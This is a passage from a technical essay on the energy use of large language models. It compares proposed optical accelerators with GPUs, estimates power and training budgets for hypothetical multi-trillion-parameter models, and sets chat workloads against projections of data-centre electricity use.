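Both inputs to attention's multiplications change with every prompt, so neither can stay stored in the processor. Rewriting one phase-change memory cell can take 5.55 nanojoules and 400 nanoseconds, according to Karimi and colleagues. That is enough energy for 18,500 digital MACs at 300 femtojoules each. SCARLET therefore sends attention to a separate optical unit that receives both inputs as light.

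The Cornell estimate rests on the same assumption and includes the energy for loading both inputs. The relevance scores still use a lot of energy because each head produces one for every pair of tokens, and the processor has to detect the scores, convert them into proportions digitally, and load the results again as light. This takes about 25 picojoules per score. In GPT-3, each score involves only 256 MACs, which would take 77 picojoules on the digital chip, so the optical processor reduces the energy of attention by no more than a factor of three.

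The advantage therefore shrinks as the context grows. Anderson and colleagues calculated it for sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, and the last column applies their equation to sequences of 131,072 tokens.

| Model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 25 | 17 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-3 175B | 73 | 45 | 27 | 5 |
| PaLM-like 540B | 190 | 140 | 94 | 16 |
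| Hypothetical 4q | 8,400 | 7,400 | 5,900 | 900 |

The results also list an advantage of 8.9 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model at all three lengths. This looks like an error, because the equation gives about 4 at 8,192 tokens.

All these figures are for full passes, as in prefill. In decode with GPT-3's attention design, each cached key or value is used for only one new query at a time, so the processor would have to load a number for every MAC. Loading each number takes at least 12.4 picojoules, over 40 times the energy of a digital MAC. This work would be better left to a digital chip, which would still have to read the KV cache.

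### What the digital baseline leaves out

Anderson and colleagues defend their comparison by noting that the 300-femtojoule figure excludes data movement. This is a strong reply for decode, because an optical processor with the weights already in place would not have to fetch them.

The energy saving depends on batch size. For a model of GPT-3's shape on an H100, the energy equation for GPUs gave 33.6 joules per token for one user, including 0.9 for reading the KV cache. If optics reduced everything except the cache reading to zero, the total would fall 37-fold. At a batch size of 256, it would fall only from 1.22 to 0.9 joules, or by 26%. With a modern cache of 500 kilobytes per token, the saving at that batch size would be about fourfold. Removing the energy for weights would therefore reduce a busy service's energy use by much less than a hundredfold, even if the optical part worked perfectly.

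### A moving target

The preprint argues that optics would still be several orders of magnitude ahead after ten years of development, even as digital chips improve. At the cited rate of tenfold every seven years, digital chips would improve 27-fold in that time. The projected optical advantage would shrink from 8,500-fold to about 320-fold for the 4-quadrillion-parameter model, but from 140-fold to about 5-fold for MT-NLG. The journal version no longer cites this rate.

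Recent progress has been slower at equal precision. Nvidia's B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second, which makes it 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, released about two years earlier. Under the older trend, efficiency would have risen by a factor of 1.9 in two years.

Measured energy agrees with the ratings. *Where Do the Joules Go?* compared the most efficient configuration of each language model on both chips, with limits of 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%, or a factor of 1.5. Its energy use ranged from 82% lower than the H100's to 53% higher. The worst result was for Qwen 3 30B with a 50-millisecond limit, where two H100s could handle batches of 128 requests and the single B200 only 64.

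If digital chips improved by another factor of 1.5 every two years, they would need over 20 years to improve 140-fold. But one generation is weak evidence for a trend, and the comparison leaves out gains from lower precision. The optical design works with 5 to 8 bits, so it is fairer to compare it with an 8-bit digital chip than with a 16-bit one. The B200's ratings imply 0.44 picojoules per MAC at 8 bits and 0.22 at 4 bits. The figure of 300 femtojoules (0.3 picojoules), which was too low for the A100, is therefore about right for a chip sold in 2026.

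Optics would also benefit from lower precision, because the energy needed to convert between digital and analogue signals rises exponentially with the number of bits. Anderson and colleagues also modelled a future version that uses 4-bit numbers and needs no holding power. Conversion would take a thirty-second of the energy, memory a fifth and amplifiers a tenth. Its energy advantage over the A100 would be a factor of over 1,900 for MT-NLG and 130,000 for the largest model. They acknowledge that this compares a future 4-bit optical processor with an A100 working at 16 bits.

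### What optical hardware has run

The proposal requires hardware that multiplies by a matrix of at least 10,000 × 10,000 weights in a single step, with inputs that change 10 billion times per second. Anderson and colleagues say that existing components can meet their energy assumptions, but that prototypes have been either much slower or much smaller. The open challenges they describe are supplying the optics with data fast enough and combining memory, converters and optics in one working machine. *ENLighten* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that large Transformers on optical chips face similar obstacles, because conversion and data movement take too much energy and the arrays are so small that they must process a model piece by piece.

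*Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the best-known peer-reviewed photonic processor so far, built by the US company Lightmatter. heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* reports that it ran the language model BERT and the image classifier ResNet about as accurately as electronic chips, and that it also generated Shakespeare-like text. According to DevX, it performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is about 2.4 picojoules per MAC if each MAC counts as two operations, which is close to the A100's rated 2.6 and worse than the H100's 1.4.

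Other optical chips are much smaller:

- *LightIN*, a peer-reviewed study from March 2026, reports 1.875 picojoules per MAC for a chip that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices, six times the 300 femtojoules of the digital baseline.
- Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, built a rack-mounted processor with nine inputs and three outputs.
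- A preprint from September 2026, *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026), describes a 16 × 16 core that ran the main matrix operations of a Transformer, including attention, in small tiles. It sorted news articles into four categories with an accuracy of 0.905, compared with 0.930 for the electronic version.

The 16 × 16 core holds 256 weights at a time, and the Cornell proposal needs about 400,000 times as many in one step.

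Optical hardware already works at a larger scale when it doesn't have to multiply by specific weights. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024), an optical unit helped train Transformers with more than a billion parameters. It performed up to 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts, or about 40 femtojoules per MAC. But the unit multiplies by random matrices, which the training method requires, so it can't run a trained model's weights.

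The British company Lumai says its optical server has run language models with billions of parameters in real time (Electronics360, *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time*, 2026). The company puts the energy saving at roughly tenfold for prefill but has not published the measurements behind that figure (Burr, *The Matrix Math That's Breaking Your Inference Stack*, 2026). Such a saving would be plausible for a processor that reloads its weights and reuses them across many tokens, but it would not confirm the much larger gains that the Cornell group expects from keeping every weight in place.

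## Power and compute budgets for serving multi-trillion-parameter models

No optical processor can yet run a model with trillions of parameters, so a power budget for serving such a model has to start from GPU measurements. Average power is the energy per token multiplied by the number of tokens per second. A billion 300-token answers per day comes to 3.47 million tokens per second, if requests arrive evenly over the day.

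### From joules per token to megawatts

ML.ENERGY's result for Llama 3.1 405B, 2.06 joules per token, works out to 5.1 picojoules per parameter per token. For the smallest hypothetical dense model from *Optical Transformers*, with 2.42 trillion parameters, the same rate gives

2.42 × 10¹² × 5.1 × 10⁻¹² J ≈ 12.3 J per token

12.3 J × 3.47 million tokens per second ≈ 43 MW

The table repeats this for the other models. All figures cover GPUs only. The 5,000-token column assumes the same energy per token as for short answers, and the last column assumes each H100 draws 490 watts, 70% of its maximum.

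| Model | Energy per token | A billion 300-token answers a day | A billion 5,000-token answers a day | H100s for the 300-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (measured rate) | 2.1 J | 7 MW | 119 MW | 15,000 |
| Sparse, 1.05 trillion | 0.25–5.3 J | 0.9–19 MW | 14–310 MW | 1,800–38,000 |
| Hypothetical 2.4T | 12 J | 43 MW | 0.7 GW | 87,000 |
| Hypothetical 16T | 82 J | 285 MW | 4.7 GW | 580,000 |
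| Hypothetical 129T | 660 J | 2.3 GW | 38 GW | 4.6 million |
| Hypothetical 4q | 21 kJ | 73 GW | 1,200 GW | 149 million |

With 5,000-token answers, the largest model's GPUs would use about 10,600 terawatt-hours a year. That is 38% of the world's electricity use in 2025, which Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* puts at 28,200 terawatt-hours.

The sparse row uses Mistral Large 4's dimensions. Its lower values assume that energy scales with the 49 billion active parameters, and its upper values assume that it scales with the total parameter count. For short answers at a batch size of 64, the energy equation gave 1.4 joules per token, or 5 megawatts, excluding static power and cache reads.

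Measurements of long answers point to the upper half of the range. The ML.ENERGY results that Oviedo and colleagues cite are 1.3 joules per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.4 for DeepSeek-R1 on B200 GPUs, before any conversion to H100s. Scaling them by total parameters, from 671 billion to 1.05 trillion, gives 120 to 215 megawatts for a billion 5,000-token answers a day. The measured answers were about 9,000 and 11,000 tokens long, so the power needed for 5,000-token answers is probably somewhat lower.

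### Which assumption moves the result most

| Assumption | Alternative | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens a day | Google's volume in May 2026, about 100 trillion a day | Up to 340 times higher |
| Large batches | One prompt at a time, as measured for Llama 3.1 405B | 60 times higher |
| 300 tokens per answer | 5,000 tokens | 17 times higher |
| Dense model | Sparse model with 5% of its parameters active | Up to 21 times lower |
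| Measured efficiency | Only the H100's arithmetic energy | 5 times lower |
| GPUs only | Whole data centre, at Google's ratio | 1.7 times higher |
| H100 | B200 | 1.5 times lower |

The number of tokens matters most. Google's products already process about 340 times as many tokens per day as a billion short answers would contain. This ratio is an upper limit on the difference in energy use, because Google's count includes input tokens, which take much less energy to process than generated ones.

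The scenarios also assume that energy grows in proportion to size, as it roughly did for batched dense Llama models up to 405 billion parameters. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model is only six times larger than the biggest of these, so the estimate for it is reasonable. The largest hypothetical model is 10,000 times larger, and nobody has measured how much energy GPUs would waste waiting for each other at that scale. But even if perfect batching eliminated all energy use except for the arithmetic, that model would still need 15 gigawatts on H100s.

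### Memory and speed

The GPUs also have to hold all the weights. At 8 bits per weight, the four hypothetical models need at least 14, 90, 720 and 23,000 GPUs with 180 gigabytes each. A popular service would need far more GPUs to handle its traffic, so this minimum matters mostly for services with few users. At 140 watts of static power per GPU, keeping one copy of the largest model ready would take about 3 megawatts, even if nobody used it.

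These minimums leave almost no room for the KV cache. With GPT-3's attention design and 8-bit numbers, the 2.4-trillion-parameter model needs 9.8 megabytes of cache per token, or 49 gigabytes for a 5,000-token request. The 14 GPUs could hold two of these requests at a time. A batch of 64 would need 31 GPUs, or about 15 with grouped-query attention.

The largest model would also be slow. A B200 needs about 22 milliseconds to read its whole memory. If each of the 800 layers occupied its own group of 29 GPUs, the groups would have to run one after another, and each token would take 18 seconds. To generate tokens at a normal reading speed, thousands of GPUs would have to share each layer and exchange results hundreds of times per token.

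With more memory per GPU, each model would need fewer GPUs. Leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027, according to the International Energy Agency's April report on AI (IEA, 2026). The four models would then fit on 3, 17, 129 and about 4,100 GPUs.

The supply of this memory also limits how many AI servers can be built. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that current production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. The 149 million H100s in the largest scenario would require servers rated at about 190 gigawatts in total, or nearly eight years of output at that pace.

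### Training compute

Training a model with N parameters before serving it would take 120N² FLOPs, at 6 FLOPs per parameter per token and Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The energy column assumes H100s running at their rated power and peak 16-bit speed, but real training runs are less efficient.

| Model | Training tokens | Training FLOPs | Energy | Time until 300-token answers take as much arithmetic |
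|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical 2.4T | 48 trillion | 7 × 10²⁶ | 0.14 TWh | 16 months |
| Hypothetical 16T | 320 trillion | 3 × 10²⁸ | 6 TWh | 9 years |
| Hypothetical 129T | 2.6 quadrillion | 2 × 10³⁰ | 390 TWh | 71 years |
| Hypothetical 4q | 82 quadrillion | 2 × 10³³ | 400,000 TWh | 2,300 years |

The last column assumes a billion answers a day. Training compute grows with the square of the model's size, while serving compute grows in proportion to it. Training compute would therefore put a dense model with 129 trillion parameters out of reach long before the 2.3 gigawatts needed to serve it became a limit.

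Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is one of the largest public estimates for a training run. Training the 2.4-trillion-parameter model would take 1.4 times as much compute as Grok 4, which looks feasible. The next two models would take about 60 and 4,000 times as much as Grok 4. Developers rarely publish these figures, so larger runs may have taken place since.

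Training text would run short at about the same point. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model would need a sixth of that, the 16-trillion-parameter model all of it, and the 129-trillion-parameter model nearly nine times as much. Developers can repeat text or use models to generate more. Google's products process 2.6 quadrillion tokens, about what the largest model would need, in less than a month, but it is unclear how much training on model-generated text would help.

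Sparse models need much less training compute. Moonshot AI trained the first Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The dense 2.4-trillion-parameter model would take over 200 times as much.

### Microsoft's totals for a billion queries

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day to models with more than 200 billion parameters use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, an average of 30 megawatts. If a tenth of the queries are long, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, or 71 megawatts. Both totals cover whole data centres, including the factor of 1.31 for idle servers and other overheads.

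Without that factor, the first total gives a mean of 0.56 watt-hours per query, compared with the median of 0.31. Most of the difference comes from answer length, which the simulation draws from an exponential distribution, where short answers are common and a few are very long. Its mean is 1.44 times its median, so a median of 300 tokens implies a mean of 433. That alone would raise the mean energy to about 0.45 watt-hours. Variation in server power, in cooling and among the three models probably accounts for the rest, because occasional high values raise a mean more than low values reduce it.

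By the same calculation, a long query uses about 8 watt-hours on average, compared with a median of 3.91. Long queries, a tenth of the total, then account for about 60% of the energy and about 65% of the output tokens. That token share is somewhat higher than the "roughly half" that Oviedo and colleagues compare with usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

They also argue that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as the leading web search engines handle, would use only 1.2 terawatt-hours a year. This figure matches their improved scenario, in which efficiency gains cut the energy for a billion queries to 0.33 gigawatt-hours. At the current 0.73 gigawatt-hours per billion, the total would be 2.7 terawatt-hours a year, or 6.2 if a tenth of the queries were long. Even the highest total is little more than 1% of what the world's data centres use.

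### How chat compares with all data centres

IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the April report, puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 for 2030. According to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), the agency's World Energy Outlook raised the 2030 figure in November 2026 to roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) gives the same total and describes it as double the current level. That total would be about 3% of the 33,600 terawatt-hours the agency expects the world to use in 2030.

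The table compares the scenarios with the 2025 total. The first, second and fourth rows multiply GPU energy by 1.7 to cover the whole data centre.

| Load | Electricity per year | Share of all data centres in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A billion 300-token answers a day, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.1 TWh | 0.02% |
| The same from the hypothetical 2.4T model | 0.6 TWh | 0.1% |
| 2.5 billion queries a day, by Microsoft's estimate | 0.7 TWh | 0.1% |
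| A billion 300-token answers a day, hypothetical 129T model | 34 TWh | 7% |

Oviedo and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day in July 2025. Ordinary chat at that volume is therefore a very small part of the total. The agency reached a similar conclusion about search, finding that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year.

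The exception is the largest hypothetical model, whose GPUs alone would draw 73 gigawatts to serve a billion short answers a day. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large "AI factories" have a projected total capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Including cooling and the rest of the server hardware, the model would use about 1,080 terawatt-hours a year, more than the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030.

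If chat uses so little electricity, other work must account for most of AI's use. The IEA expects data centres built mainly for AI to use about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies roughly 150 terawatt-hours in 2025, over 200 times the estimate for 2.5 billion ordinary queries. Training, agents, video generation, recommendation systems and underused servers could all contribute to the gap, but public data don't show how much each uses.

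Researchers also disagree about the split between training and inference. Oviedo and colleagues think that training, rapid adoption and the concentration of new capacity in a few places strain power grids more than inference does. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) cites a 2020 estimate, from before the race to train very large models, that inference accounts for up to 90% of computing costs.

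The agency starts its projection from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, so it doesn't need to resolve this. That makes the projection a more reliable guide to total electricity use than multiplying an uncertain energy per query by an uncertain number of queries, though it provides much less information about what the servers will be doing.

### How earlier projections fared

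Some well-known forecasts of computing's electricity use were far too high. Oviedo and colleagues describe a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of US electricity by 2010. Data centres' share actually peaked at about 2%. A 2015 projection put data centres' use at 8,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than a quarter of the world's electricity. Both forecasts underestimated how quickly efficiency would improve.

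The 2015 figure is eight times the agency's current projection. But Oviedo and colleagues contrast it with updated estimates of 600 to 800 terawatt-hours for 2030, and the November outlook is already 25 to 67% above those. The failed forecasts are good evidence against extrapolating a growth rate for decades, but weaker evidence that today's projections for 2030 are too high, since these start from existing factories and orders. The agency's projections have also been accurate so far, though their record is short. Data centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with them.

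Desislavov and colleagues asked whether energy per inference was growing as fast as parameter counts. They estimated the energy by dividing each model's FLOPs per forward pass by the rated efficiency of the GPUs of the time, for image classifiers released from 2012 to 2021 and language models released from 2017 onwards. The most accurate image classifier of 2021 needed 1,040 billion FLOPs per image, over 700 times as many as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. However, smaller models soon caught up with each year's leaders. By 2019, a model using about as many FLOPs as AlexNet classified 79.1% of images correctly, compared with AlexNet's 56.5%.

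They concluded that energy use was still growing exponentially for the newest leading models, but much more slowly for the efficient versions that followed a year or two later. Later language models support this. Kimi K2.6 does less than a fifth as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3, although it stores almost six times as many parameters and is far more capable.

The method used by Desislavov and colleagues covers only one pass through a model, so it does not account for the additional passes that reasoning models and agents need. They did warn that wider use could outweigh the savings, which has held up at least as well as their main finding.

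Anderson and colleagues forecast that models would take 10 to 15 years to reach the size of the smallest hypothetical model, but Kimi K3 passed it in three. Because K3 is sparse, using the forecast to predict its arithmetic energy would have given a figure 23 times too high.

### Falling energy per query, rising use

Total energy is the number of queries multiplied by the energy per query. People who expect a modest total emphasise how quickly the second factor is falling. According to the IEA, energy per AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year recently. Oviedo and colleagues expect a further 8- to 20-fold reduction from techniques that are already in use or close to it:

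| Source of savings | Range for each source | Median for an ordinary query |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, sparser or lower-precision models | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh |
| Better batching, caching and routing of queries | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh |
| Newer chips and data centres | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh |

Each row applies one source of savings to the current median of 0.31 watt-hours. The combined estimate multiplies moderate gains from all three, for example 2 × 2.5 × 4 = 20. Companies have a strong reason to make these improvements because they can then serve more customers with each chip. With even a 1.5- to 3-fold gain, a billion queries a day, a tenth of them long, would use 0.8 gigawatt-hours, about as much as a billion ordinary queries use now.

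These gains may overlap. For instance, lower precision also frees memory for larger batches, so counting both could count part of the saving twice. Some of the fall in energy per task comes from moving easy questions to smaller models, which fits CLEER's finding of no meaningful link between a model's release date and its energy use.

Total electricity use could keep rising even as energy per task falls, as it did in 2025. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity that year, according to the IEA. If energy per task fell tenfold and all this electricity went to comparable tasks, the number of tasks must have grown about 15-fold. Users are also switching to reasoning, agents and video generation, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. Google's token count grew almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026.

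The agency's projection for AI-focused data centres implies that their energy use will grow by about 25% a year. If the world's token use kept growing at Google's rate, energy per token would have to fall more than fivefold every year to stay within that projection. Newer chips have recently improved efficiency about 1.5-fold every two years, so almost all of the improvement would have to come from models and the software that serves them.

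Economists call it a rebound effect when greater efficiency causes extra use, usually by lowering the price. Rising use alongside falling energy per query doesn't prove a rebound, since demand for AI might have grown anyway. For efficiency to increase total energy use, a tenfold fall in energy per query would have to cause more than a tenfold rise in queries.

Cheaper electricity alone is unlikely to cause a large rebound in demand. The IEA puts the capital cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is about one dollar per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times a typical industrial electricity price of 8 cents. Saving electricity therefore hardly changes the price of a query. Producing more tokens with the same chip could cause a large rebound, because this lowers both the capital cost and the energy per token.

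Until about 2030, the argument that total electricity use will rise looks stronger. Companies that have paid this much for servers will try to keep them busy, so better efficiency will mostly let them do more work with the same electricity. If demand grows faster than efficiency, shortages of memory chips and grid connections should lead to higher prices or usage limits before electricity use rises much. After 2030, as those shortages ease, the IEA projects a much wider range of outcomes, and the total will depend more on how strongly people respond to cheaper tokens.
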